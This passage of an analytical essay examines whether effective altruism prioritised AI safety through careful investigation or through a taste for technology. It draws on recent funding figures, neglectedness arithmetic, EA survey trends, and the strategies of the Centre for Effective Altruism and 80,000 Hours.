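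A newer panel answered a different question, and its estimates fall on both sides of that 5%. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The same experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% in the rapid scenario. Most such catastrophes would fall far short of extinction, so the figures don't directly support the strongest version of the argument, but they do support the weaker claim that many experts take the risk of a global AI disaster seriously.

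Neglectedness has changed the most. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, consistent with the "tens of millions" mentioned in the comments on Fodor's essay. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced a single grant of $160 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November, lists expected donations for 2026 that add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $566 million given in 2025.

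The $1.85 billion is a rough figure. It counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and $1 billion of it is Coefficient Giving's budget for all catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI. But it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and gifts such as the $250 million worth of computing that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised over five years for safety and security research in the UK.

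With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, an extra $1 million now raises AI safety's resources by only 0.054% and produces about 54 units of good, compared with 10 for the rival with $10 billion. This reduces AI safety's advantage from 200-fold to about 5-fold. Excluding Coefficient Giving's entire $1 billion would raise the advantage only to about 12-fold, which 80,000 Hours would still treat as a close call. If the rival has $50 million instead, the extra $1 million does 37 times as much good there as in AI safety.

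| AI safety's yearly funding | Rival's yearly funding | Result, with equal scale and solvability |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 billion | AI safety ahead by 200 times |
| $50 million | $50 million | Equal |
| $1.85 billion | $10 billion | AI safety ahead by about 5 times |
| $1.85 billion | $50 million | Rival ahead by 37 times |

This doesn't mean that effective altruists should move their money to the philosophy of religion. The scale and solvability of AI risk may have risen since 2019, because powerful AI seems closer and researchers now have much more capable systems to study. But scale and solvability combined would have to be 37 times higher than before to restore the old 200-fold advantage. Neglectedness is therefore a much weaker main reason to put AI first than it was in 2019.

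AI safety looks less crowded when measured by staff than by money. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping them in check, compared with tens of people for many other risks. So parts of AI safety may still be short of people even though the field as a whole has plenty of money. When the two measures differ, though, the 80,000 Hours framework uses whichever shows the problem to be more crowded, which here is money.

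Funding may also keep growing. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" and cites an estimate that new philanthropic wealth could fund $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but even a few percent would exceed most of what the field expects to receive in 2026.

### What a parallel argument can show

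Fodor's parallels are a good objection to the short argument for AI safety. If newcomers hear only that experts are worried, the stakes are huge and few people are working on the problem, they have no good reason to choose AI safety over resource depletion. Telling them that something can be done helps only if they also learn how much can be done and how that compares with the alternatives.

80,000 Hours now makes a much longer case. Qureshi's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (2025) introduced an article that replaced the organisation's 2022 one. The new article argues that people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals, that such systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity, that they could succeed, that people might build them without enough safeguards despite the risks, and that work on the problem is tractable and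 neglected.

Replacing a few words would not turn the longer case for AI safety into a case against capitalism. A socialist would need separate claims about how capitalism causes suffering, what should replace it and why the replacement would do better. Socialists have written plenty about all of these, so they may well have an equally detailed case, but it would depend on different evidence. To rebut the longer case for AI safety, a critic has to show that one of its claims is false or unlikely, as Fodor tried to do with Bostrom's argument in 2018.

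## Did the movement reach AI risk by investigation or by inclination?

Fodor thinks effective altruists came to AI mainly because new technology already interested them, not because they had compared it with a wide range of other causes. He admits that their list of priorities can't prove this. In 2019 the main far-future causes at 80,000 Hours and similar organisations were nuclear weapons, AI, biosecurity and nanotechnology, all of which involve technology. But effective altruists might have considered every kind of cause and found that the most promising were technological. So Fodor searched for signs that they had ever considered his three alternatives: resource depletion, the philosophy of religion and replacing global capitalism.

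### What Fodor looked for

Fodor first searched the EA Forum. "Resource depletion" returned nothing. "Religion" returned a demographic survey of the community and an article on whether effective altruists and religious organisations could cooperate. "Socialism" returned an article about the meaning of "systemic change" and another, with three upvotes and no comments, that set out an effective altruist plan for socialism.

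He found similar results on the organisations' websites. The Global Priorities Institute said it did research to help people do as much good as possible, a goal that could easily include all three causes. But its research agenda dealt almost entirely with questions that longtermism raises in philosophy and economics. The agenda mentioned AI several times but never mentioned religion or socialism, and resource depletion appeared only in two references in an appendix. 80,000 Hours had no profile on religion or on replacing capitalism. It linked to an article by Robert Wiblin on why effective altruists don't work on resource scarcity. Fodor agreed with parts of it, but thought it had about as much substance as the typical article dismissing fears about AI as hysterical. The Foundational Research Institute wanted to reduce suffering, as many socialists and Buddhists do, but it studied the risks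 of emerging technologies.

Two of these groups also studied much stranger subjects. The Future of Humanity Institute worked on whether alien civilisations are lying dormant and whether microscopic black holes will destroy the Earth. The Foundational Research Institute published a paper on coordinating with civilisations elsewhere in the multiverse. I think this is Fodor's best evidence, because it rules out the reply that these researchers had no time for unlikely possibilities.

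Kbog defended both projects, arguing that working out why we see no aliens helps us estimate how likely humanity is to die out, and that if beings in different universes can cooperate, more of them will get what they want and fewer will suffer. Those are real reasons, but someone could give equally indirect ones for investigating whether hell exists.

The forum searches are weaker evidence. A keyword search misses any post that uses different words, and kbog named two discussions that Fodor had overlooked: kbog's own long post on capitalism, and the philosopher Amanda Askell's work on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite. Kbog thought Fodor should have asked people for examples. Fodor also didn't search for any technological causes that effective altruists ignore, so we can't tell whether religion received unusually little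 attention. We also can't tell from a search why people were silent. They may have rejected resource depletion for reasons they learned in an economics course and saw no need to repeat.

Still, effective altruists write down a lot of their reasoning, so if many of them had seriously investigated these causes, Fodor should have found more evidence of it.

### Did the comparisons come first?

Commenters answered Fodor with a list of work he had missed. But a comparison can explain why the movement chose AI only if it was made before that choice. According to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organisation has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016.

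Two items on the list are older than that: a Future of Humanity Institute book surveying catastrophic risks, many of them unrelated to new technology, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis on longtermism. The commenter who cited them also thought Open Philanthropy had done its own broad research and reached similar conclusions, but gave no details.

The book could help explain why someone who already worries about human extinction would focus on AI rather than asteroids, but not why they would focus on extinction rather than capitalism. Beckstead's thesis partly explains that choice by giving a reason to care most about the distant future. But resource depletion also affects the distant future, and what is at stake in religion lasts longer than any civilisation. So neither work makes the comparison Fodor asked for.

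Most of the other examples show that effective altruists were open to other causes, but not that they considered those causes before prioritizing AI risk. Commenters mentioned an effective environmentalism group with hundreds of members, a conference talk arguing for more attention to global warming, and an 80,000 Hours podcast about alternatives to capitalism. Kbog pointed to the movement's interest in charter cities (new cities with their own laws), but the link is dated 1 July 2019, after Fodor's essay was published.

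Some effective altruists were giving money to AI work well before 2016. In an early survey of the community, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, was the fourth largest recipient of respondents' donations, after the three charities GiveWell had picked for 2013. Poverty was the most popular cause in the same survey, so a minority had settled on AI before the movement's career advisers ranked it first. They may have had excellent reasons, but they can't have based their choice on that ranking.

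One commenter denied that technology was the movement's main focus, quoting a survey finding that global poverty was the most popular single cause. The same sentence appears in the summary of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, which also reports that more involved groups gave poverty a lower priority and AI a higher one. The second finding matters more for Fodor's argument because he was writing mostly about the major organisations.

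### Rising support for AI

Support for AI work has grown a lot since then. Global poverty was clearly the highest-rated cause in 2015, when the survey first asked for ratings. It still led in 2020, but Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that its average rating had fallen steadily while those of AI and animal welfare had risen. Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that poverty and AI had the two highest ratings in 2022, and that AI was first among highly engaged respondents. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, the two causes were tied, though 35% of respondents called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty.

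Both explanations predict this rise. If effective altruists follow the evidence, they should care more about AI as it becomes more powerful, and the most engaged should change their views the most because they have spent the most time on the arguments. If they follow their inclinations, people who like technology will join, stay and end up in charge, and everyone else will pick up their views or leave.

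Averages can also change when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom 60 put poverty first, 20 put AI first and 20 prefer something else. If 20 of the poverty supporters leave and 20 newcomers who put AI first replace them, the two causes will be tied at 40 each in the next survey. Rethink Priorities warns that this could affect its own trend lines, which compare whoever answered each year and don't follow the same people.

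The surveys do offer some evidence that people changed their minds. In 2019, Rethink Charity asked people whether the cause they prioritised had changed since they joined, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said it had. Among those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and just over half now chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area. Of all respondents who chose the long-term future, 55% had switched causes since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty.

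This counts against the simplest version of Fodor's story. Someone who joins to help the poor, and only later decides that AI matters more, probably wasn't looking for an excuse to work on computers. If inclination explains these cases, people acquire it inside the movement. But the switchers don't settle the question, because they could have changed their minds because of good arguments or because their friends had, and the survey didn't reach people who had heard the same arguments, disagreed and left.

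Where people spend their time is also connected to what they prioritise. In 2019, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where AI risk is a frequent topic, were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, after Rethink Charity accounted for other differences. People who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. Coaching may persuade people, but 80,000 Hours was giving priority in its advising to people interested in AI risk by 2025, so some coached people may have agreed before their first call. Rethink Charity's model explains only about 15% of the variation in people's choices, so it leaves out most of what leads someone to a cause.

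Causes also affect who joins. In a follow-up survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, most respondents told Elsey and Moss that the movement's ideas had drawn them in more than its specific causes. But when asked to imagine a movement that ignored the causes they cared about at the time, 31.5% thought they probably wouldn't have joined. If the movement becomes known mainly for AI, some people who would have argued for other causes will never join.

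The 2024 results contain one hint in favour of investigation. Between 2022 and 2024, the average rating of AI rose, while agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell slightly. If respondents were only becoming more committed to longtermism, both should have risen. A more natural explanation is that they saw how quickly AI was improving and concluded that it could matter within their own lifetimes. But the fall was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so this is weak evidence. The rating of animal welfare also rose, which an appetite for new technology can't easily explain, even if some animal welfare supporters are excited about lab-grown meat.

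Pedersen and Moss also found that people who gave AI a high priority were less willing to say that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. This result fits less well with the usual case for AI safety, which begins with what experts believe. People who prioritize AI could reply that AI researchers are the relevant experts and that "most topics" leaves room for exceptions. But the result suggests that expert opinion isn't what convinced many of them.

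### Testimony from insiders

The former director of the Foundational Research Institute, which Fodor had criticised, wished they could "triple-upvote" his essay, saying it matched frustrations they had felt for some time. They still thought effective altruism was more likely to do good, per member, than any other major movement, but called this a messy empirical question and complained that some conversations treated it as settled. They also wanted the movement to look more widely for longtermist causes, including ones that don't involve emerging technology. Their agreement is good evidence that Fodor had described something real, since they had no obvious reason to flatter a critic of their former organisation.

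One person said they met social disapproval for arguing against AI safety. Such disapproval could lead dissenters to stop speaking up or leave. The reply, that forum readers had upvoted a critical post, only partly answers this. Upvoting a stranger's criticism is easy, and the same reader might still be reluctant to hire the critic or fund their project.

Another commenter argued that criticism like Fodor's can itself narrow the movement. If critics keep saying that effective altruists have a "statistics ideology", people who don't care for statistics won't join, and the description will become true. Fodor replied that people who dislike utilitarianism or statistics already tend to stay away from effective altruism. One response was that plenty of members aren't utilitarians or especially statistical. Fodor and the commenter could both be right about who stays away. If so, the movement's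 early members had a large influence on its later conclusions, because they determined who else joined.

Zach Robinson, who became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2024, has described how he changed his mind about AI safety. A friend spent years trying to interest him in it without ever mentioning effective altruism, and the arguments didn't move him. He later took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career devoted to helping others as much as he could. At first he saw AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros" who put theoretical risks close to home ahead of the suffering of the poor and of caged animals. He came to take it very seriously after many hours talking with people who disagreed with him about causes but shared his principles. It mattered to him that many of these people were vegans who gave away a tenth of their income.

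Robinson presents this as a success for open-minded inquiry, and he did start out hostile to the conclusion he reached. But he had heard arguments for AI safety before, and hearing about it from people he admired made the difference. It can be reasonable to listen more closely to people who have shown they care about others. Still, being vegan and giving away a tenth of your income doesn't make you a better judge of whether AI will escape human control. If people he admired had spent those hours talking to him about resource depletion, he might be running a different sort of organisation.

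### Principles, staff and funders

In August 2024, Robinson wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that effective altruism "is not AI safety", and that CEA would promote ways of thinking, such as impartiality and a willingness to follow the truth, ahead of any particular cause. This policy is close to Toner's view of the movement as a question.

He was also open about how far CEA's programmes leaned towards existential risk. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content covered no particular cause. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. The first three weeks of CEA's introductory course explain the principles using global health and animal welfare, and the next three cover longtermism, AI risk and the idea that this may be the most important century in history.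 The course therefore introduces causes in roughly the order that people who switch causes tend to move between them.

Robinson gives three main reasons why CEA favours AI when it has to choose. Its staff tend to think existential risk is the top priority. Most of its money comes from an Open Philanthropy team that focuses on risks from emerging technologies, and he would feel wrong spending that money on, say, a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also defers to people who have thought a lot about comparing causes. He worries that this deference creates an echo chamber, in which organisers cite surveys of a leaders' meeting to justify a focus on existential risk, invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, and then survey them again.

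Fodor's account depends on this mechanism, and the person who described it was not trying to support him. Each step is reasonable, so the group can grow more confident without learning anything new about AI, even if nobody in it is biased or lazy. But the process would strengthen whichever cause started ahead, so we can't use it to judge whether AI risk deserved its early lead.

Robinson argues against matching CEA's priorities to those of the whole community, because members haven't all thought equally hard about the question and because he sees the community as CEA's team, not its customers. Several people objected under the announcement. One quoted an analogy with a Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its funding from a group interested only in cardiology. The center hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its big conferences to the heart.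 That would be fine, but the center shouldn't have a name that suggests it represents all of medicine. Robinson says he would like more varied funding.

A later critic of CEA on the forum likes the principles-first idea but thinks CEA has put too much weight on growth. The critic thinks effective altruism has become more ideological and less truth-seeking over time, and that CEA should ask whether the movement still lives up to its principles. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* also supports putting principles first but makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people can use the phrase as cover for promoting the same classic mix of causes. It argues that a good transition to a world with AGI should be a major focus of the movement, though far from its only one, and that the movement should take up problems beyond what people usually call AI safety.

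That complaint is a useful correction to Fodor, because habit can also keep a movement from turning to AI. One forum user says many people in other fields already agree that AI is the most important issue of our time but don't want to abandon careers they built by following the movement's advice ten years ago.

### 80,000 Hours bets on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. It says its values haven't changed and that it is responding to events. Its staff had come to think AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and they saw a chance to have influence before laws and norms are set. They call the decision a bet that might not succeed.

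This explanation fits the investigation account well, since forecasters had come to expect AGI sooner. But it explains why an organisation that already ranked AI first decided to concentrate on it, not how AI came to be ranked first in 2016, when AGI looked much further away. As part of this shift, 80,000 Hours now plans "little to no investigation" into careers in areas unrelated to AI, so it is less likely to notice if one of those areas turns out to be better.

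Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours accepts part of this worry. Replying to a forum post that treated the shift as a clear sign of where the movement was heading, she agreed that there were some concerning signs of people losing sight of the good they had set out to do. But she had also met people in AI safety who questioned the field's prevailing views. She would love to see more research comparing causes, though she thinks it is hard to stay open to changing course while focusing enough on the current one to succeed.

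A forum user called untanglerfish proposed a practical way to do both. Because the new strategy depends on AGI arriving soon, 80,000 Hours could publicly promise to return to a broader focus if investment in AI falls below a stated amount, or if models fail to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, so the proposal would mainly make those signs specific and public.

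A promise like this would test the two accounts better than another survey. People who chose AI because of the evidence should be able to say beforehand what evidence would make them leave, and then leave if it appears, while those who chose it because it fascinates them would be more likely to find a new reason to stay. AI has kept improving quickly since the announcement, so 80,000 Hours has not yet had to make that choice.
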